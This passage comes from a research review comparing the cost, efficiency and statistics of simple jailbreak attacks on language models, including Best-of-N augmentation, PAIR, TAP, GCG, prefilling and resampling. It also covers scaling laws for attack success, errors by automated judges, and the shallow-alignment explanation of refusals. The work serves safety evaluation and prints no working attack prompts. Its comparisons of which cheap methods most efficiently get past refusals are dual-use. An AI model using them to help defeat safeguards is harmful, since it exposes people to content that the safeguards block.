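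These estimates use the best kind of random change for each model. With the average kind, PAIR would be cheaper on all three Llama models. The ranking therefore depends on the model and on whether the estimate uses the best or the average kind, so the near-tie on Llama 2 isn't a general result.

Plain resampling would sometimes be even faster. On Vicuna 7B, sending the same request 25 times at temperature 1 raised the success rate by 46 percentage points over a single greedy reply. At 0.14 seconds per query, that is under 8 seconds per additional success, compared with 11 seconds for the best random change.

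### Watered-down and wrong answers

These calculations count all successes equally, although Vega and colleagues argue that some are less valuable because PAIR and DeepInception often "water down" the request. PAIR softens it, while DeepInception tends to produce a discussion of how someone might fulfil it. When the request was for an insult, DeepInception got the outline of a spy film with no insult in it, but the judge still counted this as a success.

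If only one in four DeepInception replies contained what the attacker wanted, the 13.6 seconds per additional success would become about 54 seconds per useful answer. Vega and colleagues give examples of replies that lack the wanted content but don't measure how often they occur, so the true correction is unknown.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured a related loss. They made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics problems, and then used jailbreaks to get answers. This let them check whether the answers were correct, which is difficult with harmful requests. If a model without the added refusals answers a share A of the questions correctly, and the jailbroken model answers a share B correctly when it doesn't refuse, the "jailbreak tax" is

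(A − B) / A.

Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of the school mathematics problems. PAIR reduced its accuracy by up to 91%, to roughly one correct answer in twelve. Many-shot jailbreaking, which puts many examples of compliance before the request, largely preserved accuracy but succeeded on fewer than 20% of the biology questions. Across the eight attacks, there was no clear link between success rate and loss of accuracy.

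Some of the accuracy loss must come from the model reasoning worse, not from a changed question. Nikolić and colleagues instructed TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), which searches for prompts similarly to PAIR, to leave the core of each question intact. The model still lost more than 40% of its accuracy on the hardest competition problems.

They also reworded mathematics problems to mention harmful subjects, to test refusals that a developer had trained into a model. PAIR and TAP got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of these problems, but its accuracy fell by up to 26%. They didn't test random augmentation or prefilling, so their results don't show whether those methods produce more accurate answers.

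Larger Llama 3.1 models didn't lose less accuracy than smaller ones when jailbroken, but newer evidence suggests that more capable Claude models do. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, using harmless biology questions. Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort lost minimal accuracy under nearly all the attacks. Losses tended to persist on tasks that needed a lot of reasoning, and were also substantial in preliminary tests with agents. Inaccurate answers may therefore add little to the cost of requesting facts from strong models, though an attack that changes the request can still get an accurate answer to a question the attacker didn't mean to ask.

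### Simple methods against gradient search

The largest differences in time are between simple methods and GCG, the gradient-based search. In their 2023 priming study, Vega and colleagues took an average of 0.98 seconds per reply opening when generating 20 at once on a data-centre graphics processor, or 8.01 seconds when generating one at a time. They expected a person could write one in under a minute. They estimated that optimisation-based attacks could take one to two hours per request.

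An automatically written opening is therefore thousands of times faster to produce than a GCG prompt, and a handwritten one is at least 60 times faster. However, the estimate for GCG didn't come from a timed run in the same experiment. GCG also solves a harder problem, because it has to find text for the user's part of the prompt, while prefilling requires control of the reply.

Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment*, compared two methods that add text to the end of a request. In their method, LIAR, the small language model GPT-2 writes random continuations of the request. LIAR took 0.078 seconds to produce one continuation, while GCG took 15 minutes to produce one prompt, more than 11,000 times as long. On average across six models, LIAR succeeded on 79.5% of requests within 100 tries, while GCG succeeded on 86.4% with one finished prompt.

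The published times per unit of success are 10.21 for LIAR and 18.07 for GCG, but LIAR's figure seems to contain a unit error. LIAR's 100 tries on each of 104 requests take 811 seconds in total, which gives 10.21 only if the seconds are treated as minutes. With the units corrected, LIAR takes about one hundredth as long as GCG per unit of success.

Even that comparison leaves out the time the target model takes to reply. On Vicuna 7B, a reply of 32 tokens took 0.19 seconds. If the other models took as long, LIAR's speed advantage would fall to about 30-fold, or about fivefold with replies of 150 tokens. The target's replies take up most of the running time of a method that prepares prompts quickly but needs many of them. Beetham and colleagues also judged success by matching phrases, which can count useless replies as successes.

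*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) measures compute in arithmetic operations instead of seconds, so the result doesn't depend on the hardware. It estimates that a model with N parameters needs about 2 × N × L operations to process L tokens. GCG needs a lot of compute because each step runs the target model on 128 candidate prompts and also computes gradients. Fixed templates need only the target's reply and a judgement, while PAIR also runs a model that rewrites the prompt.

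On Qwen2.5 7B, Ehghaghi and colleagues found that reaching a 50% success rate took about 400 trillion operations per request with GCG, 39 trillion with PAIR and 23 trillion with randomly chosen templates. They gave each attack at most ten steps, far fewer than GCG normally uses. The amounts are also doubtful, because the input lengths they report for the judge imply about 30 trillion operations for a single judgement. The order of the three methods is more reliable than the size of the differences between them.

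### The price of Best-of-N

Hughes and colleagues put the cost of 100 Best-of-N tries on GPT-4o at $8.66, which they round up to $9. This includes both the target model and the separate use of GPT-4o as the judge. They don't specify whether it is the cost for one request or for all 159 in their test.

The other reported figures suggest that the cost covers all 159 requests. For 100 tries, the reported cost is $3.21 on GPT-4o mini and $21.67 on Gemini 1.5 Flash, with the judge accounting for 95% in both cases. The same judge should cost about the same for the same number of replies, so the gap makes sense if the program stopped working on each request once it succeeded. GPT-4o mini complied much sooner, which would have left fewer replies to judge.

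The listed costs also rise almost exactly in proportion to the number of tries, which suggests that Hughes and colleagues averaged them over the full run of 10,000. If so, $8.66 is too low for the first 100 tries, when many more requests were still active than later in the run. Dividing the cost of the full run by the total number of tries implied by the success rates gives about 0.3 cents per try, or roughly $30 for the first 100 tries on the whole set. About 78 of the 159 requests had succeeded by then, so the cost per success is less than 50 cents with either total.

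Each additional success costs more as the number of tries grows. On GPT-4o, going from 100 to 10,000 tries raised the listed cost a hundredfold, to $866, while the success rate rose from 49% to 89%. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, 10,000 tries cost $3,428 and succeeded on half of the requests.

An attacker could save money by reading the replies instead of paying for a judge, but reading them would take time. Hughes and colleagues read every reply that the judge flagged, and their figures don't include that work.

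Finding a prompt that works repeatedly costs more than getting a single harmful answer. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates this cost by multiplying the price per attempt by the number of candidate prompts and the number of attempts on each. Suppose one attempt costs 0.3 cents and an attacker must try 300 candidate prompts to find a reliable one for lemon cake. Trying each candidate once costs 90 cents, but trying each 20 times costs $18. Discarding most candidates after a quick first test lowers the cost.

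### Equal numbers of calls

Besides paying for repeated tries, attackers face company limits on how fast they can send requests, and repeated harmful requests can lead to warnings or a suspended account. For this reason, *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 attacks the same maximum number of calls to the target model and counted calls to helper models separately.

Given up to 100 calls per request, Best-of-N succeeded on an average of 81.3% of 200 HarmBench requests across five models, compared with 60.8% for PAIR and 24.1% for DeepInception, which had only eight templates to try. However, PAIR needed fewer calls per success on GPT-4o, about 37 compared with 118 for Best-of-N. On the two open-weight gpt-oss models, Best-of-N needed fewer, about 40 and 86 compared with 170 and 258 for PAIR.

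Which attack looks stronger can also depend on the call budget. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP led Best-of-N by 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls but trailed it by 91.5% to 96.0% after 100, so a comparison at only one of these budgets would have been misleading.

He and colleagues also tested three newer commercial models, with at most 20 calls on each of 100 JailbreakBench requests. They didn't report target calls per success, but the success rates and the 20-call cap limit it to the ranges below.

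| Model | Best-of-N success rate | Best-of-N target calls per success | TAP success rate | TAP target calls per success | TAP helper calls per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7% | 267–286 | 50% | 21–40 | 90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2% | 981–1,000 | 12% | 148–167 | 387 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 148–167 | 43% | 28–47 | 114 |

On GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, TAP needed fewer calls in total, even counting those to its helper, a small open-weight model. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the totals were similar, but helper calls would cost much less than target calls in practice. With a small budget, feedback therefore saved more than it cost on these models, whereas results on older open-weight models suggest the opposite.

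The comparison may understate Best-of-N's success rate, because He and colleagues set the target's temperature to zero where they could, and Hughes and colleagues had found that the method works better at temperature 1. The comparison also used only twenty tries, while the attack's success rate keeps rising over thousands.

Random changes were more useful when combined with other methods. The best method in the study, ReCode, has a helper model reword the request once per try, then adds random character changes and a fixed template. It counts as a simple jailbreak because it doesn't revise prompts in response to the target's replies. On GPT-5, it succeeded on 85% of requests, with an average of 7.2 calls to the target and as many to the helper. Without the random changes, its success rate was 63%.

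### Long prompts and repeated replies

A short request and a prompt with 100 examples each count as one call, although the longer prompt takes far more computation. Fang and colleagues counted tokens and found that PAIR succeeded often but used many more tokens per query than some other effective attacks.

*Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) compares attacks with an equal number of tokens instead. If the request has P tokens and the attacker adds L tokens of other text, a budget of B tokens pays for

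N = B / (P + L)

tries. With 100,000 tokens, an attacker could send a 100-token request 1,000 times, or 100 times with 900 tokens of added text. In that study, adding harmless text always gave a higher success rate for the same budget than repeating the request without it. The budget covers only the tokens that the target model processes, so preparing the text is free.

Adding examples of compliance to a prompt can reduce the number of calls an attack needs but increase the total number of input tokens. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Hughes and colleagues added 100 made-up exchanges to Best-of-N and reached the same success rate with about 22 times fewer calls. But a prompt with 100 exchanges is probably well over 22 times as long as the request alone, so the attack would use more input tokens in total.

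A model can also process a prompt once and then write several replies to it. Each extra reply takes less computation than a reply to a new prompt, so with random augmentation it is not always best to change the prompt for every reply. Under one fit to Biroli's experiments, the best number of replies per garbled version is about four when processing the prompt takes as much computation as writing a reply, and about nine when it takes four times as much. When requests are short and replies are long, processing the prompt takes relatively little computation, and one or two replies per version are enough.

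### Missing comparisons

None of these studies compares all five simple methods on the same model with the same budget. He et al. left out prefilling, sampling settings and examples of compliance. They also didn't test repeating the unchanged request, so their results can't separate the effect of random changes from that of extra tries. Of the five methods, Ehghaghi et al. tested only rewording, through their templates.

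The newest models in the equal-budget tests are GPT-5 (August 2025), Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (both February 2026). The published results for these models include calls and success rates but not token use or prices. He and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate how specific and convincing the replies were, but not whether they were correct. The cost of a correct and useful answer from a current model is therefore still unknown for every method in the table.

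## Statistical studies of repeated attempts and imperfect judges

An attacker who pays for more tries needs to know how many more requests will succeed as a result. If each try at a request succeeds with probability p, the chance that all N tries fail is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially as N grows. But p varies widely between the requests in a benchmark, and the average chance of failure across those requests falls much more slowly.

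### Requests that differ in difficulty

Suppose a model refuses to give recipes for a large number of cakes, and the chances of getting them on a single try range evenly from 0 to 1. The share of recipes that the attacker still lacks after N tries is the average of (1 − p)^N over all values of p:

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^N dp = 1/(N + 1)

After nine tries at each recipe, the attacker still lacks 10% of them, and after 99 tries, 1%. If every recipe instead had exactly a 50% chance of being obtained on each try, the one-try success rate would be the same, but the attacker would lack only 0.2% after nine tries.

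The hardest recipes cause the difference. After N tries, the attacker has almost certainly obtained any recipe whose chance of success per try is well above 1/N, so most of the missing ones have chances around 1/N or lower. How quickly the attacker obtains more therefore depends on how many recipes have chances close to zero.

To make this general, let the density of requests near p = 0 be C × p^(b−1), where C and b are positive constants. When b is 1, the requests are spread evenly, and when b is below 1, they pile up near zero. For small p, (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−Np), so for large N the share still refused is approximately

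∫₀^∞ C p^(b−1) e^(−Np) dp

The upper limit can be infinity because the exponential makes the contribution of larger p negligible. Substituting u = Np takes N out of the integral:

C N^(−b) ∫₀^∞ u^(b−1) e^(−u) du = C Γ(b) N^(−b)

The gamma function Γ(b) doesn't depend on N, so the result is a power law, and ten times as many tries always divide the refused share by 10^b. With b = 1 and C = 1, the refused share is 1/N, which matches the result for the even spread when N is large. With b = 0.3, ten times as many tries only halve the refused share.

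### The power law in Best-of-N

Hughes and colleagues fitted a formula of this kind to the results of their random-augmentation attack:

−log(ASR) = aN^(−b)

ASR is the attack success rate after N tries, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each model. When the rate is high, −log(ASR) is almost the same as the share still refused. At a rate of 90%, −log(ASR) is 0.105 and the refused share is 0.10. At 50%, they are 0.69 and 0.50, so the fitted curve differs somewhat from the one derived above.

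They then fitted the formula to the first 1,000 tries and forecast the rate at 10,000. For text, the forecasts were off by an average of 4.4 percentage points. Forecasts to 7,200 tries were off by 6.3 points for images and 2.5 for speech. The forecasts were accurate for models with low final rates but consistently too low for models with high ones.

The published success rates at 100, 500 and 10,000 tries allow a rough check of whether b stays constant. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, b is about 0.28 over both intervals, as a power law requires. On GPT-4o, b rises from 0.33 to 0.41, which fits Hughes and colleagues' observation that this model's curve bends slightly. On Claude 3 Opus, b falls from 0.39 to 0.35, but Hughes and colleagues attribute the flattening to their procedure, which counted a request as a failure if a person rejected the reply at which the program had stopped, even though more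 tries might have succeeded.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain where the power law comes from. They reanalysed the Best-of-N data and confirmed that each request's curve falls exponentially, while the average over requests follows a power law on most models. They also proved that if the density of p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, behaves like p^(b−1) near zero across requests, the average follows a power law with exponent b, and that under mild conditions only such a density can produce one.

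Their account also explains an exception, Llama 3 8B, where −log(ASR) fell faster than any power law. The attack had succeeded on every request within the permitted number of tries, so no group of nearly impossible requests slowed the fall in the average.

This suggests forecasting from the distribution of chances instead of extending the curve. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family with two parameters, b and c. The share still refused after N tries is then exactly

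[Γ(b + c) / Γ(c)] × [Γ(c + N) / Γ(b + c + N)]

When both parameters equal 1, this is again 1/(N + 1). For large N, it falls as N^(−b). An evaluator can therefore forecast the refused share after N tries by measuring it after n tries, estimating b from the same data, and multiplying the measured share by (n/N)^b. If the attacker still lacks 40% of the recipes after 100 tries and b is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 tries is 20%.

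Feng and colleagues tested the forecasting method on 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks, two models and two judges. When it used 100 tries to forecast the success rate at 1,000, it was off by an average of 1.66 percentage points. A naive method, which treats each request's observed success rate as its true chance, was off by 12.04 points. The naive method forecasts that any request that failed all 100 tries will never succeed.

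They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, adversarial suffixes written by a model trained for that purpose did better than random text changes on the first try. Random changes were ahead by the 15th try, and after 1,000 tries they had succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for the suffixes.

### The case for a log-normal law

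In September 2026, Biroli disputed the power law and proposed that the chances are roughly log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve across requests. This distribution has fewer extremely hard requests than any power law implies. Under this proposal, the refused share falls slowly at first and faster later, with an exponent that rises roughly with the logarithm of N.

On Qwen 2.5 7B, with the HarmBench classifier as judge, the measured exponent rose from 0.13 at 30 tries to 0.24 at 100, 0.53 at 1,000 and 0.65 at 3,000. If it had stayed at 0.24, the refused share would have fallen by a factor of about 2.3 between 100 and 3,000 tries. With the measured exponents, it fell by a factor of about 4.6.

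A rising exponent alone doesn't rule out a power law. For the even spread, where the refused share is 1/(N + 1), the exponent climbs from 0.67 at two tries to 0.99 at 100 and levels off at 1. The two laws differ in whether the exponent ever levels off, and in Biroli's data it hadn't levelled off by 3,000 tries.

Biroli also fitted each law to results from 100 changed versions of each request and compared the forecasts with a separate run of 10,000 versions. On Qwen 2.5 7B, with his main judge, the log-normal forecast of the refused share was typically off by a factor of 1.2, the Beta forecast by a factor of 1.9, and the power-law forecast by a factor of 2.0. When a reply counted only if two judges flagged it, the log-normal forecast was off by about 5% and the other two by about 40%.

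These results favour the log-normal law, but they cover a narrow range of conditions. The long runs used two small Qwen models and added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt. Biroli tested garbled text only up to 100 versions per request, where the laws barely differ. For the fit, he drew 300 replies to each version, or 30,000 per request, more than the 10,000 in the attack he was forecasting. In a further test with 200 HarmBench requests and stricter labels, all the laws gave about equally accurate forecasts, because many of the requests never succeeded.

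*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) reports a third pattern, in which success grows slowly, as a polynomial, when the attacker only draws more samples, but exponentially when the attacker also injects adversarial text into the prompt. Biroli saw a switch to exponential behaviour without any injection and attributes it to the limited number of requests. In any finite set, the attacker eventually succeeds on everything except the hardest request. From then on, the curve depends only on that request and is exponential. When he used smaller subsets of his requests, the switch came earlier, as this explanation predicts. The explanation accounts for his data, but he didn't test the injected prompts that Halder and colleagues studied.

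### Data that would settle the question

The laws differ most in their predictions for very hard requests, and existing experiments contain few of these. In Hughes and colleagues' test of GPT-4o, about 18 of the 159 requests had still not succeeded after 10,000 tries, so the rest of the curve depends on those 18. A decisive experiment would need thousands of requests, including many with a chance of success below one in 10,000 per try. It would test ordinary garbled text on several models, with perhaps 100,000 tries per request.

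The program should also keep trying after a success, because the number of successes gives a much better estimate of a request's chance of success than when the first one occurs. The researchers could then fit the laws to the early tries and check whether the exponent levels off in the later ones.

Such an experiment also needs a very accurate judge. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, every request appears to have at least a 0.1% chance of success per attempt, and the rare successes needed to tell the laws apart can't be distinguished from the judge's mistakes. This seems to have happened in part of Biroli's data. With his main judge, the attack appeared to succeed on every request. But for the 20 hardest requests, people reviewed 97 replies that only that judge had flagged and found just two to be harmful.

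Neither law allows for requests that can never succeed. Hughes and colleagues suggest that, on current trends, their attack may eventually work on any request. No finite experiment can confirm this, because a request that has failed 10,000 times may have no chance of success or a chance as high as about 0.03% per attempt.

The choice of law matters little for forecasts of up to ten times the tested number of tries, since even the simple power law was usually off by only a few points. It matters more to a company that runs 1,000 tries and wants to predict how successful an attacker would be with a million. If the log-normal law is right, a power law fitted to the early tries will underestimate that success.

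### Resending the request as a baseline

Repetition alone can produce a high any-success rate, so a new attack should have to beat plain resampling with the same number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues showed that this can be hard on an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat. They sent it 160 unchanged requests from an earlier comparison by Chu and colleagues, which had given each of 17 jailbreaks about 50 tries. With 50 replies per request at temperature 2.0, they got at least one success on 83% of the requests.

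In the earlier comparison, the best jailbreak reached 88% on the same model, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but most of the elaborate attacks apparently did worse than asking the same question again at a high temperature. Chu and colleagues compared each attack with a single reply to the plain request, which succeeded only 31% of the time, so every attack looked useful.

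Plain resampling is a weaker baseline on some newer models. Struppek and colleagues got answers to only 7% of their requests after asking Qwen3-Next Instruct 115 times. Researchers therefore have to measure the baseline for each model instead of carrying it over from Llama 2.

In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (April 2026), Broadwater used repetition to check ordinary safety benchmarks. Broadwater sent about 225 requests from AIR-BENCH 2024, a benchmark based on regulations and company policies, to GPT-4o and three open-weight models. Each model first answered three times at temperature 0, much as in a normal benchmark, and then 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8.

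With three replies per request, 81.7% of request-model pairs showed no failure. With more replies, some requests that had looked safe produced failures, and the estimated failure rates stabilized only after about 20 to 50 replies. Models with similar benchmark scores differed in failure rate by up to a factor of two, and their ranking changed.

Broadwater concludes that tests with few replies systematically underestimate the risk. Such tests do undercount the requests that sometimes fail. A request that fails 5% of the time will show no failure in 86% of tests with three replies, but in only 8% of tests with 50. However, small tests don't systematically underestimate the average failure rate per reply, which has the same expected value for three replies as for 100. Broadwater also counted incoherent replies as failures, so the failure rate is not a jailbreak rate.

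The baseline also depends on the judge. When Nguyen and colleagues re-sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2 in an October 2026 experiment, phrase matching counted all 50 as successes, twice as many as their strictest judge did. They leave open how many of the successes were incoherent text that the judge wrongly accepted.

They also showed that the number of tries can reverse the ranking of two attacks. On Vicuna, an attack that rewrites refused prompts succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 replies, while DeepInception, the story template, succeeded on 32% with one reply. When both were limited to five replies, DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. The change also cut the separate starting points for rewriting from five to one, so the limit on replies may not explain the whole fall.

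### How a judge's mistakes change the rate

A judge can make two kinds of mistake. It can miss a real success, or it can count a failure as a success. Let α be the true success rate, TPR (the true positive rate) the share of real successes that the judge counts, and FPR (the false positive rate) the share of failures that it also counts. With one reply per request, the expected attack success rate is

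E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that each actually comply with half of the requests. The judge labels 80% of each model's replies correctly, but its errors differ between the models. On the first model, it catches 76% of the successes and counts 16% of the failures as successes, so the reported rate is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5, or 46%. On the second, it catches 90% of the successes and counts 30% of the failures as successes, so the reported rate is 60%. The second model therefore looks much less safe, although the two are equally safe.

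If a researcher knows both error rates, the formula can be turned round to recover the true rate:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The judge's error rates have to come from human labels for the same model and attack. Chouldechova and colleagues note that studies rarely report these rates separately. They cite a case in which two judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harm but rarely made this mistake with other models. Attacks that add meaningless text may cause similar errors if the target answers with nonsense and the judge mistakes it for compliance.

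False positives matter most when real successes are rare. If a model complies with 1% of requests, and the judge correctly identifies 90% of the successes but counts 5% of the failures as successes, the reported success rate is about 5.9%. Roughly five out of six reported successes are false positives.

Biroli's main judge flagged 4.4% of all replies, but only 14% of those flags were correct. The HarmBench classifier flagged 0.3% of replies, and 79% of its flags were correct, but it caught only 30% of the harmful replies that at least one of the two judges found.

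The two judges together may also have missed most of the harmful replies. People checked 96 replies that neither judge had flagged and found three harmful. If that share held for all 3.8 million unflagged replies, the judges would have missed about four harmful replies for every one that either caught. This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on three replies, but it is a reason to check unflagged replies as well as flagged ones.

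Judges also differ in how they rank attacks, not only in how strict they are. In the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, persuasive rewording ranked first when a language model was the judge, with an average success rate of 52.7%, but its rate was only 6.7% when a trained classifier was the judge. DeepInception's rate was 37.3% with the language model and zero with the classifier. Translation into rarely used languages ranked first with the classifier but last with the language model.

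### Mistakes over many tries

False positives accumulate over repeated tries just as real successes do. Suppose a model never gives out the lemon cake recipe, but the judge wrongly marks 1% of its refusals as successes. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that, if these mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 50 tries is 39.5%.

If each try truly succeeds with probability p, the judge flags it with probability q = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p), where TPR and FPR are the judge's true and false positive rates. The reported chance of success over K tries is then 1 − (1 − q)^K. When p is much smaller than FPR, this figure mostly reflects the judge's false positives. Over thousands of tries, even a very good automatic judge is not enough, so Hughes and colleagues read every reply that theirs flagged.

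The thresholds that Vega and colleagues used in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* are a less demanding remedy. Three of the researchers labelled 1,220 sets of 25 replies by whether at least one reply in the set really complied. For each kind of random change, the team then chose the threshold with the lowest average of the false positive rate (the share of sets with no compliant reply that were counted as successes) and the false negative rate (the share of sets with at least one compliant reply that were counted as failures).

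| Kind of change | Compliant replies required | False positives, one reply enough | False positives, with threshold | False negatives, one reply enough | False negatives, with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters replaced | 3 of 25 | 19.7% | 4.9% | 0% | 10.2% |
| Characters added | 2 of 25 | 15.6% | 7.3% | 2.5% | 10.0% |
| Characters deleted | 2 of 25 | 17.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% | 7.8% |
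| String inserted at a random place | 3 of 25 | 12.9% | 6.5% | 5.1% | 10.2% |

For replaced characters, the threshold removed three-quarters of the false positives, but it also rejected about a tenth of the real successes. The average of the two error rates fell only from 9.8% to 7.6%. For unchanged requests and for strings added at the start or end, no higher threshold did better than requiring one compliant reply.

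The judge's mistakes also seem to cluster on certain requests. For requests with replaced characters, the chance of at least one mistake in 25 replies was 19.7%. If the mistakes were independent, this would imply an error rate of about 0.9% per reply and only about a 0.1% chance of three or more mistakes. The chance based on the human labels was 4.9%. The judge evidently misclassified replies to some requests repeatedly, which a threshold can't correct.

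A threshold also hides the rare successes that make repeated attempts dangerous. If a request truly succeeds on 4% of tries, an attacker who needs only one useful answer has a 64% chance of getting it within 25 tries, but the chance of three or more successes is only 8%. Human review of the flagged replies avoids this loss, though it takes far more work.

### Requests that are not harmful

Even with a perfect judge, a success rate is misleading if the requests are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the 160 requests that Chu and colleagues had written for their comparison, ten for each of 16 categories that companies' usage policies prohibit. Models had answered 31% to 52% of the requests without any jailbreak, and 80% to 94% in some categories.

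Many of these answers did not violate the policies under any reasonable reading. The requests about adult content included questions about how adult website subscriptions work and how to use adult dating apps successfully. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten requests about political activities, one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if answered, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Chu and colleagues had nevertheless reported a success rate of over 80% in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and treated this as a failure to enforce the policy.

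Harmless requests raise the reported success rate of every attack, because the model would answer them without one. If 30 requests out of 100 are harmless, an attack still scores 30% when the model refuses all the others. Subtracting the rate for plain requests removes most of this effect, but not the effect of borderline requests, which a model may refuse once and answer on the next try. Resampling alone raises the rate most easily on these requests, so they probably account for part of the 83% on Llama 2.

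The mix of subjects among the test requests also matters. When Biroli ran his attack on HarmBench requests and scored the responses with his main judge, the typical chance of success per try ranged from about 2% to 7% across the benchmark's six categories. With stricter labels, he found no clear difference between categories. Feng and colleagues warn that their fitted parameters describe one set of requests under one combination of attack, model and judge, and that a different set could change every forecast.

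## Theories of why refusals give way

Researchers have three main explanations for why such simple jailbreaks work. According to the shallow-alignment account, refusal training changes little beyond the first few tokens of a reply. According to the generalisation account, models refuse less reliably when a request looks unlike those in their refusal training. In the mixture account, a model is a blend of a safe and a harmful distribution over replies, and each example in the prompt shifts the balance between them. Each account was developed from a different kind of attack and fits that kind best.

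### Shallow alignment

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared chat models with their base models, the versions before chat and safety training. They argued that the two differ mainly in how they begin a reply to a harmful request.

They first showed that even a base model, which has no refusal training, will usually refuse a harmful request if its reply begins like a refusal. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the 330 instructions in a benchmark called HEx-PHI. When the researchers prefilled its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For the base version of Gemma 7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. In ordinary text, a refusal usually follows an apology like this. A developer can therefore make a model look safe only by making such openings more probable. The chat version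 of Llama 2 began 96.1% of its replies with one of two stock phrases.

Qi and colleagues then measured how far the chat and base models differ at each point in a harmful answer. They gave both models the request and the answer so far, and compared their probabilities for the next token using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = Σ P_chat(v) × ln[P_chat(v) / P_base(v)]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and D is zero when the two models give the same probabilities. Suppose the base model starts a lemon cake recipe 90% of the time and an apology 10% of the time, while the chat model starts the recipe 1% of the time and the apology 99% of the time. The divergence at the first token is then about 2.2. If both models give the same probabilities for the next ingredient after the recipe begins, the divergence there is zero. For both the Llama and Gemma models, the measured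 divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

If safety training changes the first few tokens of a reply most, prefilling should work because the attacker supplies those tokens. Llama 2 7B Chat almost never answered the harmful requests without prefilling, but it gave harmful replies to 42.1% of them after five prefilled tokens of a harmful answer, 51.5% after ten and 57.0% after forty. Most of the rise came within the first five tokens, as expected. This theory also explains why repeated sampling works, since if the model happens to sample an unusual opening, it may not go on to refuse. Further training to refuse after a harmful start made both attacks less successful, which suggests that the shallowness of safety training is a cause of the weakness.

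The measurements cover only a few models, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cautions that such findings don't establish that later training affects only style. Shallowness also depends on the training method. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to assess a request before deciding how to respond. The model's divergence was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision, and then faded.

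### Why training mostly changes the opening

Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. People who write example replies have no reason to begin a harmful answer and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies, and once its replies to harmful requests nearly always open with an apology, the model is almost never trained to recover from a harmful start.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) add a mathematical reason in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. When developers fine-tune a model on a refusal, the loss for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. The loss changes with the token's score (the number the model converts into a probability) at a rate of −(1 − p). If the first word of an apology has a probability of 1%, the rate is −0.99. If the next word then has a probability of 99%, the rate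 is only −0.01, so the training signal is 99 times as strong for the first word.

Their theorem covers the idealised case in which the base model is almost certain of every later token, but in their measurements on two Llama models, the later probabilities were only around 0.5. At that level, the training signal is still about half as strong as for a very improbable first word, so the effect must be weaker than the theorem suggests. The theorem also limits how far training moves the weights. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) similarly attributes shallow alignment to a weak training signal at later tokens.

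Lyu and colleagues also showed that a reply that opens safely can still turn harmful. They let Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 2 9B begin with a refusal, then inserted a short harmful passage at a random point in it. Both models continued harmfully more than 75% of the time. This fits the finding that training barely changes later tokens, but it also shows that a model tends to continue the text it has just been given anywhere in a reply, not only at the start.

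Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, found more direct evidence of this tendency in Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small open-weight model. Language models use attention to draw on earlier tokens. When Kwon blocked attention from the early part of the reply to the prefilled words, refusals rose from 3% to 24%. When Kwon instead blocked the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt, refusals were at 1%. In the base version, which has no refusal training, blocking attention to the prefilled words cut harmful content from 64% to 25%. The prefilled words therefore seem to work mostly through ordinary continuation, not by switching off a safety mechanism.

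Many of the reasoning models that Struppek and colleagues tested wrote harmful material in their reasoning and then refused in the final answer. This is compatible with the account, because the final answer gives the model a second opening, where a shallow refusal can also appear. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compare the break between reasoning and answer to a built-in filter on the output.

### Requests unlike the training examples

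Shallow alignment doesn't explain why rewording a request works, since the attacker changes only the request and the model still starts to comply. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think past-tense requests work mainly because they differ from the examples in refusal training.

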